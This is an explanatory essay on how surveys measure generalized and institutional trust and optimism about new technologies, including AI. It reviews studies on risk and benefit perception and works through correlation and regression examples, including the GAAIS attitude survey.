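# Trust in other people and optimism about new technologies

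## What surveys ask about trust, benefit and impact

Trust in other people and optimism about technology are separate attitudes. A person can think most people are untrustworthy, doubt the companies and officials in charge of a new technology, and still expect it to do a lot of good. Social scientists have several competing explanations for this combination and have looked for evidence in surveys about nuclear power, genetically modified food, vaccines and artificial intelligence (AI). The conclusions they can draw from those surveys depend on the exact questions people answered.

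### Trust in most people

Generalized trust is the belief that one can rely on most people, including strangers. Researchers usually measure it with a single question. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults that began in 1972, ask people whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful" in dealing with others. The survey's *trustnv* entry gives that wording for the 2021, 2022 and 2024 rounds.

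According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another*, the share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew asked 36,908 adults the same question in 2023-24 and got 34% again, so the long decline seems to have levelled off. Pew leaves out the General Social Survey's 2021 round because that survey had moved from mostly face-to-face to mostly online interviews. *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned data essay from Well-Being in America, puts the General Social Survey's 2024 figure at 24.8%. The change of method may account for part of the gap, and Pew's 34% is the safer number.

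The measured level of trust also depends heavily on the wording of the second answer. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for its essay compares the usual question with a version in which the alternative is that most people cannot be trusted. In February 2025, 55% of Americans gave the trusting answer to that version. Many of the people whom researchers count as distrusting appear not to think badly of others, but only to think it wise to be careful. It is not surprising for a careful person to be hopeful about a vaccine.

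Toshio and Midori Yamagishi's General Trust Scale (1994) replaces the either-or choice with six statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are about other people: that most are "basically honest", "trustworthy", "basically good and kind" and "trustful of others", and that most "will respond in kind when they are trusted by others". The other is "I am trustful". Zhang (2021), in *Assessing Two Dimensions of Interpersonal Trust*, gave these and 21 similar statements to 491 adults, most of them British, and found that statements about "most people" and statements about "I" formed two distinct clusters. The Yamagishi scale therefore combines two related but different things, thinking well of others and being a trusting person.

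The Yamagishi scale and the short survey questions do not agree very closely either. Hoang, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*, gave 155 American students six measures of trust in one sitting. Scores on the Yamagishi scale correlated at only 0.32 with scores on three trust questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The sample is small and young, but the result suggests that two studies of "trust" may rank people in rather different orders if they use different measures.

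Americans who give the distrusting answer are, on average, younger, poorer and less educated than those who give the trusting one. In Pew's 2023-24 survey, 26% of adults under 30 said that most people can be trusted, against 44% of those aged 65 and over. About one in five adults with household incomes below $30,000 gave that answer, compared with half of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Black (21%) and Hispanic (23%) Americans gave it about half as often as White (40%) and Asian (38%) Americans, and a gap remained after Pew's researchers adjusted for education, income, party and other characteristics. They say that experiences such as losing a job or facing discrimination can lead people to trust others less. Where people live also seems to matter a little. The researchers estimate that an otherwise average person is 7 percentage points more likely to trust others in a neighbourhood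 full of college graduates than in one with very few.

Answers to the trust question are fairly stable. Pew asked it of 4,451 people in both 2020 and 2025, and 73% answered the same way each time. Pew Research Center's *Trust and Distrust in America* classed as "low trusters" the 35% of respondents who gave the distrusting answer to all three questions about whether most people can be trusted, would be fair, and try to help. Of that group, 67% still thought it better in most situations to work with others than to rely on oneself.

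### Trust in institutions and in devices

Institutional trust is trust in the particular bodies that build, run or regulate a technology, such as companies, regulators or scientists. In *Trust and social capital*, the economist Yann Algan favours defining trust in both people and institutions as the belief that they will live up to one's expectations of good behaviour. The two kinds of trust differ in their object. Respondents have no particular stranger in mind when judging "most people", but they know, or think they know, something about the federal government or a chemical company.

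Trust in other people and trust in institutions tend to go together. In Pew's data, 22% of Americans who trust most people say they can trust the federal government most of the time, compared with 11% of those who do not. According to Pew, scholars have not agreed on whether falling trust in institutions lowers trust in people or the reverse.

Some survey questions ask about trust in other people only in a particular role, such as voter. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 51% of Americans trusted the democratic judgement of the American people, 42% trusted officeholders and candidates, and 33% trusted the news media. The 51% is not a measure of generalized trust, because someone can expect a stranger to return a lost wallet and also to vote foolishly.

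Trust in a device is also different from trust in its maker. Trusting a self-driving car means expecting it to drive safely, while trusting its maker means expecting the company to be honest about the times the car did not. In *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, participants rated the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" from 0 to 10, and also said how far they trusted products such as Google's self-driving car and Apple's Siri. The "I trust" statement is one of only two that make up the scale's score for acceptance of AI, so a researcher could not sensibly use the scale to conclude that trust in AI leads to acceptance.

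### Benefit, risk and size of impact

"Optimism" about a technology may mean that a person expects it to do much good, to do little harm, or only to have a large impact. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans about each of these expectations for AI separately, in a single questionnaire in June 2025.

| Term | Meaning | Pew's question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | How much good a person expects a technology to do | Rate its benefits "for society as a whole", from very high to very low |
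| Perceived risk | How much harm a person expects from it | Rate its risks, on the same scale |
| Size of impact | How much a person expects it to change things, for good or ill | Has it been made "a bigger deal than it really is", a smaller one, or "described about right"? |
| Acceptance | Willingness to have it used or built, doubts included | Should it play a big role, a small role or none in, for example, developing new medicines? |

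Surveys need separate questions about benefit and risk because a person's view of one doesn't determine their view of the other. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 25% of Americans rated AI's benefits as high, 57% rated its risks as high, and 15% did both. Three in five of those who saw high benefits also saw high risks, about the same proportion as in the whole public. Pew also asks in a single question whether AI makes people more excited than concerned, but the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", combines people who feel both strongly with people who feel neither. For the same reason, psychologists often score positive and negative attitudes to AI on two subscales, as *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* illustrates.

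Pew's question on size is a rough measure because it records whether people think the talk about AI is overblown, which depends on the talk they have heard. Somebody who expects AI to transform the economy and has read many articles predicting that will answer "described about right", and so will somebody who expects modest changes and has heard modest claims. It would be clearer to ask people how much AI will change society over a stated number of years, and then, separately, whether the change will be good. Otherwise, a group that expects "big effects" may be either fearful or hopeful. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research mainly from North America and Europe, warns more generally that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

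### Three senses in which distrust and optimism coexist

A person can think most people untrustworthy and still expect a technology to do good. Counting such people requires asking the same respondents both questions. About two thirds of Americans do not say that most people can be trusted, and a quarter see high benefits in AI. From those figures alone, the share who belong to both groups could be anywhere from zero to a quarter of Americans.

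Distrust of other people and optimism about a technology can coexist across a country's population, in the sense that distrusting people, as a group, are at least as hopeful as trusting people. This may not be true even where many individuals are both distrusting and hopeful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 34 people in 100 trust others and 66 do not, and that half of the trusting but only 40% of the distrusting expect much good from a technology. Then 17 trusting people and about 26 distrusting people are hopeful. Most of the hopeful people distrust others, even though distrusting people are less likely to be hopeful.

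Finally, distrust and optimism can coexist across countries, if nations with little generalized trust are keener on a technology than nations with a lot. National levels of trust differ widely. The World Values Survey's question, reproduced in Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly*, offers "need to be very careful" as the alternative to trust. According to Our World in Data (2024), over 60% of people in the Nordic countries say most people can be trusted, compared with around 26% in France and Italy and as few as 5% in Colombia and Peru. Peru's low figure probably isn't due to the question's wording, since Our World in Data also shows that a large share of Peruvians say others would take advantage of them.

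Assuming that a pattern across countries also holds among individuals is called the ecological fallacy. Trusting people could be more hopeful about new technologies in every country, while low-trust countries are more hopeful on average because they are younger or growing faster. A national average may also describe few people well. In Brazil, Pew Research Center found that 29% of White adults but 12% of Black adults say that most people can be trusted.

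### Reading a correlation and a standardized coefficient

Most of the evidence comes as one of two statistics. One is the correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two sets of answers move together. To calculate it, researchers express each person's two answers as distances from the average in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average), multiply the two distances, and average the products across people. The result runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. Zhang found a correlation of 0.63 between being a trusting person and agreeableness, the personality trait of warmth and cooperativeness, so each accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. The correlation of 0.32 between the Yamagishi scale and the World Values Survey questions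 means about 10%, and the 0.13 Zhang found between thinking others trustworthy and being extraverted means less than 2%.

In a large survey, even a tiny correlation can be "statistically significant", which means only that chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. With 10,000 respondents, a correlation of 0.03 passes the usual test but accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation. Imprecise questions shrink correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 is perfect reliability. The Japanese version of the Yamagishi scale used in *Does macro-level general trust influence second language communication?* had an estimated reliability of 0.84. If a question about benefit had a reliability of only 0.60, a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as about 0.21.

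The standardized coefficient, written β, answers a narrower question: by how many standard deviations does an outcome differ, on average, when one predictor is a standard deviation higher and the other predictors stay fixed? With two predictors the formula is

β₁ = (r_y1 − r_y2 × r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the outcome with each predictor and r_12 is the correlation between the predictors. Take another invented case. Perceived benefit correlates at 0.20 with generalized trust and at 0.40 with institutional trust, and the two kinds of trust correlate at 0.40 with each other. The coefficient for generalized trust is then (0.20 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.05, and the one for institutional trust is about 0.38. Among people who trust institutions equally, in other words, trust in strangers hardly matters.

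That 0.05 does not prove that generalized trust has no effect. If trusting strangers leads people to trust institutions, which in turn raises their hopes for a technology, then holding institutional trust fixed hides this indirect effect. Leaving out age, income and education can also mislead. All three are associated with trust and may well be associated with views of technology too, in which case trust and optimism could be correlated without either affecting the other. Neither statistic can show which attitude came first.

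### Four explanations

The carry-over view is that trust in people extends to the technologies they make and manage. The targeted-distrust view is that people distrust those who control a technology but still largely believe in its benefits. The substitution view is that people who distrust humans find machines attractive as a replacement. The attitude-first view is that people first like or dislike a technology, then judge its benefits, risks and managers to match.

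## The view that trust in people carries over to technology

Few people can check for themselves whether a nuclear reactor is safe or whether an edited gene will harm a cow, so they have to rely on engineers, companies and regulators. According to the carry-over view, people's trust in these groups extends to the technology. Those who trust them expect fewer accidents and better results, so they are more willing to accept the technology. People who trust strangers also tend to trust those in charge. The view therefore seems to predict that distrustful people will be pessimistic about new technologies. It can account for distrustful optimists only if the link between trust and optimism is weak.

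### Why people would go by trust

Judging a technology by the people behind it is often sensible. Patients can't assess a surgical technique, but they can learn something about a surgeon's training and a hospital's record, and if both are good they have reason to expect the operation to help. Trust is a reason to expect benefit as well as safety, because a good drug regulator rejects both dangerous medicines and ones that don't work.

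Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, define social trust as the "willingness to rely on those who have the responsibility" for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and public safety, so it is a kind of institutional trust. In their account, people trust those who seem to share the values that matter to them in the case at hand, and this trust raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk. They report that this model fitted the views of University of Zurich students on pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well.

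*Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* (Koralesky, Sirovica and colleagues, 2023) examined how trust relates to acceptance of genetic engineering in farming. It reports three online surveys, of 1,338, 1,080 and 1,227 Americans and Canadians. Participants rated how much they trusted whoever was proposing the technology, how beneficial and how risky it was, and how acceptable its risks were. Perceived benefit had the largest effect on acceptance in all three surveys. Trust affected acceptance mainly through perceived benefit and perceived risk, to a similar degree through each. A direct effect of trust was clear only in the third survey, where it was small. One participant who found modified wheat acceptable explained, "I rely on the expertise of the farmers and scientists".

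### Trust, confidence and cooperation

The most developed version of the carry-over view is the Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model of the risk researchers Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher. In this model, trust is a judgement about other people's intentions, and confidence is the belief that things are under control and will go as expected. People trust those whose values resemble their own and have confidence in those who have performed well in the past.

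Suppose a company wants to put up a mobile phone mast near a woman's home. She forms an impression of what the company cares about from what it has said and done, and compares this with the values the case brings to mind, such as her children's health or a good phone signal. The closer the match, the more she trusts the company, because a company that shares her values should decide as she would. She also looks at its record. If its other masts have kept within the legal limits for years, she has confidence that this one will too. Both trust and confidence make her more willing to cooperate, here by accepting the mast. In other cases cooperation might mean following official advice or buying a product.

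In the model, a person can have some confidence in an organisation without trusting it. Another participant in the surveys by Koralesky and colleagues, for example, granted that big agricultural companies may be able to assess modified food properly, but thought "their intellect is completely blinded by the profit margin". The model also allows trust to affect confidence, since people who trust an organisation's motives may judge its failures less harshly.

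In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*, Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) tested the trust and confidence model in a telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents about electromagnetic fields, which masts and power lines produce. They reported that the model fitted the answers very well after minor changes, and that both trust and confidence affected people's willingness to accept such fields in their neighbourhood.

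Some of the links differed from the model's predictions. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) recount in *Trust in motives, trust in competence* that past performance was only weakly linked to confidence in the Swiss survey, while trust affected confidence directly. Siegrist and his co-authors suggested that most people knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge anyone's record, and so inferred competence from good intentions. If so, people may have little to go on except values when a technology is new. A later questionnaire by Earle and Siegrist found a stronger link between performance and confidence for a familiar risk, but for an unfamiliar one the weak link was instead between confidence and cooperation.

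Twyman and colleagues also tested the model with an experiment, which can show cause where questionnaires can't. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and train travel. On each trial the students saw advice from a government agency and from a consumer organisation. One advisor's figures were typically within about 5% of the right answer and the other's within about 20%. The students learned which was better during 16 trials with feedback, then made 16 more estimates without any. Each advisor came with a photograph and a short text, which showed that the advisor had answered five questions about values either exactly as the student had or in exactly the opposite way.

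The researchers measured how much a student relied on the better advisor by the distance between the student's estimate and each piece of advice:

reliance = |estimate − worse advice| / (|estimate − worse advice| + |estimate − better advice|)

If the better advisor says 10 deaths per million, the worse one says 20, and the student settles on 14, reliance is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. A score of 0.5 means that the student relied on both equally. Average scores were 0.61 when the government agency was the better advisor and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. Students also relied more on advisors who shared their values, regardless of accuracy. Performance and shared values therefore had separate effects, as the model requires. The students only estimated risks, so the experiment did not test whether people who trust an advisor expect more good from a technology.

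The trust discussed so far is trust in particular organisations. The full model also allows people to differ in their general readiness to trust, which connects it with generalized trust. Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle (2005), in *Perception of risk*, studied this part of the model with a random sample of 388 people living in Switzerland. They measured generalized trust (which they call general trust) and general confidence, the conviction that "everything is under control". People with more of either perceived less risk from a range of hazards. Older people perceived more risk, and women perceived more risk than men from technological hazards but not from other kinds. Older people are also more trusting in American surveys. If the same is true in Switzerland, ignoring age would make the link between trust and low perceived risk look weaker than it is.

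This is the most direct support for the broad form of the carry-over view. Thinking well of people in general seems to have been enough for the Swiss respondents to feel safer, even without trust in a particular regulator.

### How strong the link is

In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and Cvetkovich had 91 American students rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, trust in the authorities in charge, and their own knowledge of each. Trust correlated strongly with perceived risk and perceived benefit for the hazards the students knew little about, but not significantly for those they knew well. This fits the carry-over view, since people who know a subject can judge it without relying on others.

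But 91 people are too few to rule out a correlation. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.16 would go undetected about two times in three.

Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, from bicycles and vaccinations to nuclear power and asteroid impacts. The participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and online workers in the United States. They kept the original questions almost word for word and registered their main analysis in advance. When people's trust in the authorities was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was 0.16 standard deviations lower and perceived benefit 0.16 standard deviations higher.

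The finding about knowledge did not replicate. The coefficient for trust and perceived risk was −0.15 among people who felt they knew little and −0.18 among those who felt they knew a lot. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it is in the opposite direction from the original result. Knowledge made no significant difference to the link between trust and perceived benefit. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the first result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that people rely less on authorities now that they can look things up online.

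This counts against one explanation of the carry-over, but not against the carry-over itself. People who feel well informed about nuclear power still can't inspect a plant, so they may depend on the authorities almost as much as anyone else, and may be aware of that. There is a hint of this in the replication, where trust had a slightly stronger link with perceived risk among people who felt they lacked control over a hazard (−0.13) than among those who felt they had plenty (−0.10). However, the difference is again very small, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in detail.

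The 0.16 comes from comparing each person's ratings of different hazards. Somebody who trusts the regulators of X-rays more than the regulators of pesticides will tend to think better of X-rays than of pesticides, but this doesn't show whether trusting people are more hopeful than distrusting people. The study's closest comparison between people is the correlation between each participant's average trust in the authorities and average perceived risk, which was −0.22. Squaring that correlation shows that trust accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in average perceived risk. Those differences are themselves modest, accounting for 16% of the variation in risk ratings, compared with 29% for differences between hazards.

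Studies of new technologies give a somewhat larger figure. *Factors Influencing Public Risk Perception of Emerging Technologies* (2023), a meta-analysis from Dalian University of Technology in China, combines the results of 272 papers on genetic modification, nanotechnology, AI and information technology. The average correlation between trust and perceived risk was −0.30.

| Source | Whose trust, and in what | Correlation or coefficient |
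|---|---|---|
| Pauer and colleagues | One person's trust in the authorities for different hazards | −0.16 with perceived risk, 0.16 with perceived benefit |
| Pauer and colleagues | Different people's average trust in the authorities | −0.22 with average perceived risk |
| *Factors Influencing Public Risk Perception of Emerging Technologies* | Different people's trust in a technology or in those behind it | −0.30 with perceived risk |

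The figure in the last row may be higher partly because the researchers counted trust in the technology itself, as well as trust in governments, firms and scientists. Saying that one trusts mobile payments is close to saying that they are safe, so a correlation between the two answers is not surprising.

Correlations in single studies varied widely around the average, from −0.80 to 0.18. Some of this variation was between countries. The link was stronger (−0.39) in countries where people are less willing to accept unequal power than in countries where they are more willing (−0.29). The kind of technology made no significant difference. Siegrist (2021) concluded instead, in the literature review *Trust and Risk Perception*, that the importance of trust varies by hazard as well as by group of respondents. The two conclusions are compatible, because the four new technologies compared are much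 more alike than hazards such as bicycles and asteroids. The link between trust and perceived risk also differed in a survey of four European countries, from weak in Spain and France to moderate in Britain and Sweden.

Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, had already rejected both the claim that trust is strongly related to perceived risk and the claim that it hardly matters. They argued that the relation depends mostly on how morally important the issue is to people and how much they think they know about it. The role of knowledge looks doubtful after the replication. Siegrist also cautions in the review that most of the research consists of surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, so trust in managers may be partly a result of liking the technology.

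### How many distrustful people would be optimists

Even if the carry-over view is entirely right, a link of this size leaves room for a great many distrustful optimists. The following calculation is an illustration and not an estimate from survey data. Suppose that trust and optimism both follow the bell curve known as the normal distribution, that they are jointly normal, and that they correlate at *r*. Call the half of the population with lower trust distrustful, and the half with higher optimism optimists. The share of distrustful people who are optimists is then

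1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*.

The formula can be derived from a graph. With everything measured in standard deviations, a person's optimism is *r* times their trust plus √(1 − r²) times everything else that affects it. On a graph with trust on the horizontal axis and "everything else" on the vertical axis, people form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. The optimists are the people above a certain straight line through the centre. When *r* is 0, this line is horizontal, and the distrustful optimists fill the upper left quarter of the circle. When *r* is above 0, the line tilts by an angle of arcsin(r), which narrows the slice of distrustful optimists from π/2 to π/2 − arcsin(r). All distrustful people together fill half the circle, an angle of π, so dividing the slice's angle by π gives the formula.

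With the 0.16 that Pauer and colleagues found for perceived benefit, about 45% of distrustful people are optimists, against 55% of trusting people.

| Correlation between trust and optimism | Optimists among distrustful people | Optimists among trusting people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.16 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 80% |

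Optimists would be common even among the most distrustful people. At a correlation of 0.16, a person two standard deviations below average in trust, lower than about 98% of the population, would still have a 37% chance of being more optimistic than most people. Distrustful optimists would be rare only if the correlation were near the strongest found in single studies.

In this calculation, an optimist is anyone more hopeful than the typical person. If most people are gloomy about a technology, many of these optimists will be a little gloomy too. Pew found that 25% of Americans rate the benefits of AI as high, so a stricter test would count only the most hopeful quarter. At the same correlation, that quarter would include 21% of distrustful people and 29% of trusting people. This gap is more noticeable, but distrustful people would still make up over 40% of the group.

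The calculation also uses a correlation for trust in authorities, although the puzzle is partly about trust in other people in general. If trust in strangers affects optimism only by making people trust the authorities, its correlation with optimism is its correlation with trust in the authorities multiplied by the correlation between that trust and optimism. If the first correlation were 0.30, an invented figure, the result would be 0.30 × 0.16, or about 0.05, and 48% of people who distrust strangers would be optimists. A survey of a few hundred people would be too small to distinguish this from no relation.

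### Less risk is not more benefit

Research on the carry-over view deals mostly with perceived risk, while optimism is mainly about benefit. The Swiss study of general trust measured perceived risk, as did the papers in the meta-analysis. This difference matters because perceived risk and perceived benefit are only weakly related. Their average correlation in the meta-analysis is −0.29, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other.

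The link between trust and perceived risk therefore provides almost no information about the link between trust and perceived benefit. If trust correlates at −0.30 with perceived risk, and perceived benefit correlates at −0.29 with perceived risk, the correlation between trust and perceived benefit could mathematically be anywhere from −0.82 to almost 1. If trust and perceived benefit were related only through perceived risk, it would be about 0.09. People who trust others could, in principle, feel safe with a technology but think it fairly useless.

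The evidence is better for trust in institutions. The original study of 25 hazards and its replication both asked about benefit as well as risk, and in the replication trust was linked equally strongly to each. The objection is therefore weaker for this kind of trust, but it still applies to how the link works. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that the negative relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit shrank once they held trust constant, as would happen if trust produced part of it. But with the replication's coefficients, trust alone would produce a correlation between risk and benefit of only about −0.03 (−0.16 × 0.16), so most of the relation must come from something else. One possible source, on the attitude-first view, is that people who simply like a technology tend to call it both useful and safe.

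Which institutions people trust also seems to matter. In *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a Chinese survey about genetically modified food, people who trusted industrial organisations more saw less risk, but this trust had no significant direct effect on perceived benefit. People who trusted public organisations more saw more benefit, but this trust had no significant direct effect on perceived risk. A shopper who distrusts food companies might therefore worry more about modified food without expecting less benefit from it. If trust in anyone simply carried over to optimism about everything, we would not expect this combination of distrust and optimism.

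The surveys by Koralesky and colleagues included a small experiment on the same point. In the first survey, they told participants that one of 15 groups, chosen at random, had proposed editing cattle genes to help the animals stand the heat. The groups ranged from university scientists and dairy farmers to grocery stores and animal advocates. Perceived benefit did not differ significantly between groups, but perceived risk did. Trust is a hard way to explain that difference, since participants saw the least risk when the proposal came from private industry scientists. The experiment is a weak test of the carry-over view, however, because trust varied little with the proposer. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust ranged from 2.1 for grocery stores to 2.5 for dairy veterinarians.

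Newer research on AI covers benefits as well as risks, but some of its questions can't separate the two. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, includes a question on whether the benefits of further AI development outweigh the risks, on a scale from 1 (risks definitely outweigh benefits) to 7 (benefits definitely outweigh risks). It also has questions on whether advances in AI will have a negative or positive impact on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. The first question, like Pew's on excitement and concern, puts good and bad expectations on a single scale. If distrust raises perceived risk but doesn't change perceived benefit, distrustful people will still appear less hopeful than trusting people on such a scale.

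## The view that distrust is aimed at the people in control

A person can think a technology company is dishonest and still think its products work. If they work well, that may even be a reason to worry more. A camera network that recognises every face is better at finding a lost child than one that recognises only half, but it is also better at tracking a government's critics. On the targeted-distrust view, many distrustful people expect the companies and officials in control of a new technology to misuse it, but still believe it can do a lot of good.

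On the targeted-distrust view, distrust mostly raises perceived risk. If trust carried over from people to new technologies, distrust would lower perceived benefit about as much as it raised perceived risk. The Chinese survey about genetically modified food fits the targeted-distrust view for trust in industrial organisations, but not for trust in public ones.

### Why hopes might survive distrust

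People can often see the benefits of a technology for themselves. A tourist who points her phone at a menu and gets a translation doesn't need to trust the company behind the app to know that it helps. She can't see whether the company sells a record of where she ate, so she has to rely on her opinion of the company. Distrust can therefore affect her fears more than her hopes.

Benefits and harms also seem to come from different people. It is natural to credit a new drug or program to the scientists and engineers who invented it, and to blame surveillance, layoffs and skipped safety tests on the organisations that chose them. Someone who admires human ingenuity and despises large companies would then expect a technology to be powerful and its owners to abuse it.

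Both arguments allow that distrust can reduce hope. Some benefits depend on the decisions of the people in control; a company can, for example, price a useful drug out of most patients' reach. Other benefits lie in the future, so nobody can check them yet. We should therefore expect people who distrust companies to be somewhat less hopeful than others and much more worried.

### Trust and distrust as separate scales

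The view draws on an older idea, that trust and distrust can both be present in the same relationship. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) argued for this in *Trust and distrust*, whereas researchers often treat the two as opposite ends of one scale, so that anyone who trusts a company less must distrust it more. A later review, *Models of interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006), describes them as dimensions that "can vary independently". A diabetic may be quite sure that a company's insulin is pure, and just as sure that the company will charge as much as it can get away with. If a survey asks only how much she trusts the company, she may choose the middle answer, as would somebody who has never heard of it.

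Researchers in Britain found something similar in attitudes to government. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) asked people about how the government regulates five risks. They used principal-component analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to move together. The answers formed two dimensions, one of general trust and one of scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*, built on this to develop a model of "critical trust", in which people rely on an institution while remaining sceptical about it. For example, a shopper might follow a food agency's advice about eggs while suspecting that the agency listens too much to farmers.

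Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* used British surveys from around the time of the government's public debate on genetically modified crops in 2002-3. Scepticism was widespread. Among more privileged people it undermined trust, as it would if the two were opposite ends of a single scale, but among working-class and less educated people the more sceptical were also the more trusting. If this is right, critical trust, which combines scepticism with trust, may be more common in some social groups than in others.

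Critical trust is a mixture of attitudes toward one institution, whereas the targeted-distrust view is about attitudes toward an institution and a technology. The older work is still relevant because it makes positive expectations in a distrustful person less surprising. It also gives researchers a reason to measure distrust with its own questions instead of inferring it from a low trust score.

### A survey of attitudes to AI

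Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, measured trust in people and distrust of corporations, and compared them with hopes and worries about AI. Their attitude scale has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The positive subscale has 12 statements, including "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence", "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job". The negative subscale has the other eight, including "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" and "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people".

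The researchers reversed the scoring of the negative subscale, so a person who strongly agrees that AI is dangerous gets 1 and a person who strongly disagrees gets 5. A high score on the positive subscale therefore means that the person sees a lot of good in AI, and a high score on the negative subscale means that its possible harms don't trouble the person much.

In early July 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, 300 adults in the UK filled in this scale online. They also completed the six-statement Yamagishi scale of generalized trust, a 13-statement scale of distrust towards corporations ("Corporations are driven by greed" is one of the statements) and a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then estimated how far each kind of trust predicted each subscale, holding fixed the other kind, age, gender, education, computer expertise and five personality traits.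 The results were these standardized coefficients:

| Predictor | Positive subscale (higher = sees more good) | Negative subscale (higher = less worried) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized trust | 0.159 (p = .005) | 0.068 (p = .24) |
| Corporate distrust | −0.164 (p = .003) | −0.315 (p < .001) |

People who trusted others more were more positive about AI's benefits, but not significantly less worried about its harms. People who distrusted corporations were less positive about the benefits and more worried about the harms, and the link with worry was almost twice as strong.

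The size of these effects is easier to judge on the original five-point scale. The average respondent scored 3.85 for corporate distrust, 3.61 on the positive subscale and 3.14 on the negative one, so most of the sample had a low opinion of corporations and a fairly high opinion of AI. For someone with the maximum distrust score of 5 who is average in every other respect, the regression predicts a score of about 3.46 on the positive subscale, still above the midpoint of 3 and so favourable about AI's benefits, and about 2.79 on the negative subscale, which is on the worried side.

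Schepman and Rodway's explanation is that people may credit the good things about AI at least partly to individuals and blame the bad things more on corporations. They did not test this conjecture, since they never asked respondents who deserved the credit or the blame. Researchers could ask that and then check whether trust in people predicts hope mainly among those who credit AI's benefits to individuals. Schepman and Rodway also suggest that a strong suspicion of corporations may give some people a negative view of AI altogether, which would explain why such suspicion lowers the positive score too.

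### How much the survey can show

The table seems to support the claims that corporate distrust matters more for worries than for hopes and that generalized trust matters only for hopes. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. A coefficient can be significant on one subscale but not the other without differing significantly between them, and Schepman and Rodway did not test the difference.

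A rough test is possible from the published figures. Because the same people answered both subscales and the predictors were the same, the standard error of the difference between two coefficients is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the coefficients and ρ is the correlation between the parts of the two subscales that the predictors leave unexplained. The standard errors are all about 0.056. The study does not report ρ, but the subscales themselves correlate at 0.48, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess. That makes the standard error of the difference about 0.06. For generalized trust, the difference between 0.159 and 0.068 is 0.091, or about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. For corporate distrust the difference is 0.151, or about two and a half standard errors, which probably isn't.

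Controlling for agreeableness may also have hidden part of the link between generalized trust and worry. The personality questionnaire measures agreeableness partly through statements about trusting people, and more agreeable respondents were significantly less worried about AI's harms (0.125). With agreeableness held fixed, the coefficient for generalized trust shows only what trust adds beyond it. People who trust others may well be less worried about AI than people who don't, with the regression attributing the difference to agreeableness.

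Part of the −0.315 coefficient for corporate distrust may come from people expressing that distrust twice. Two of the eight negative statements are "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people". Somebody who thinks corporations are greedy is likely to agree with both, whatever they think of the technology. Respondents were also more inclined to agree with these two than with most of the other negative statements. It would be useful to know the coefficient for the other six statements alone.

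The idea of separate scales also creates a difficulty, because the survey measured *trust* in people but *distrust* of corporations. If answers to positive questions tend to go together, and answers to negative questions do too, trust in people would predict hopes better than worries, and distrust of corporations would predict worries better than hopes, even if nobody distinguished between people and corporations. The table shows this pattern. To rule out this explanation, a survey would need to measure both trust and distrust of people and of corporations.

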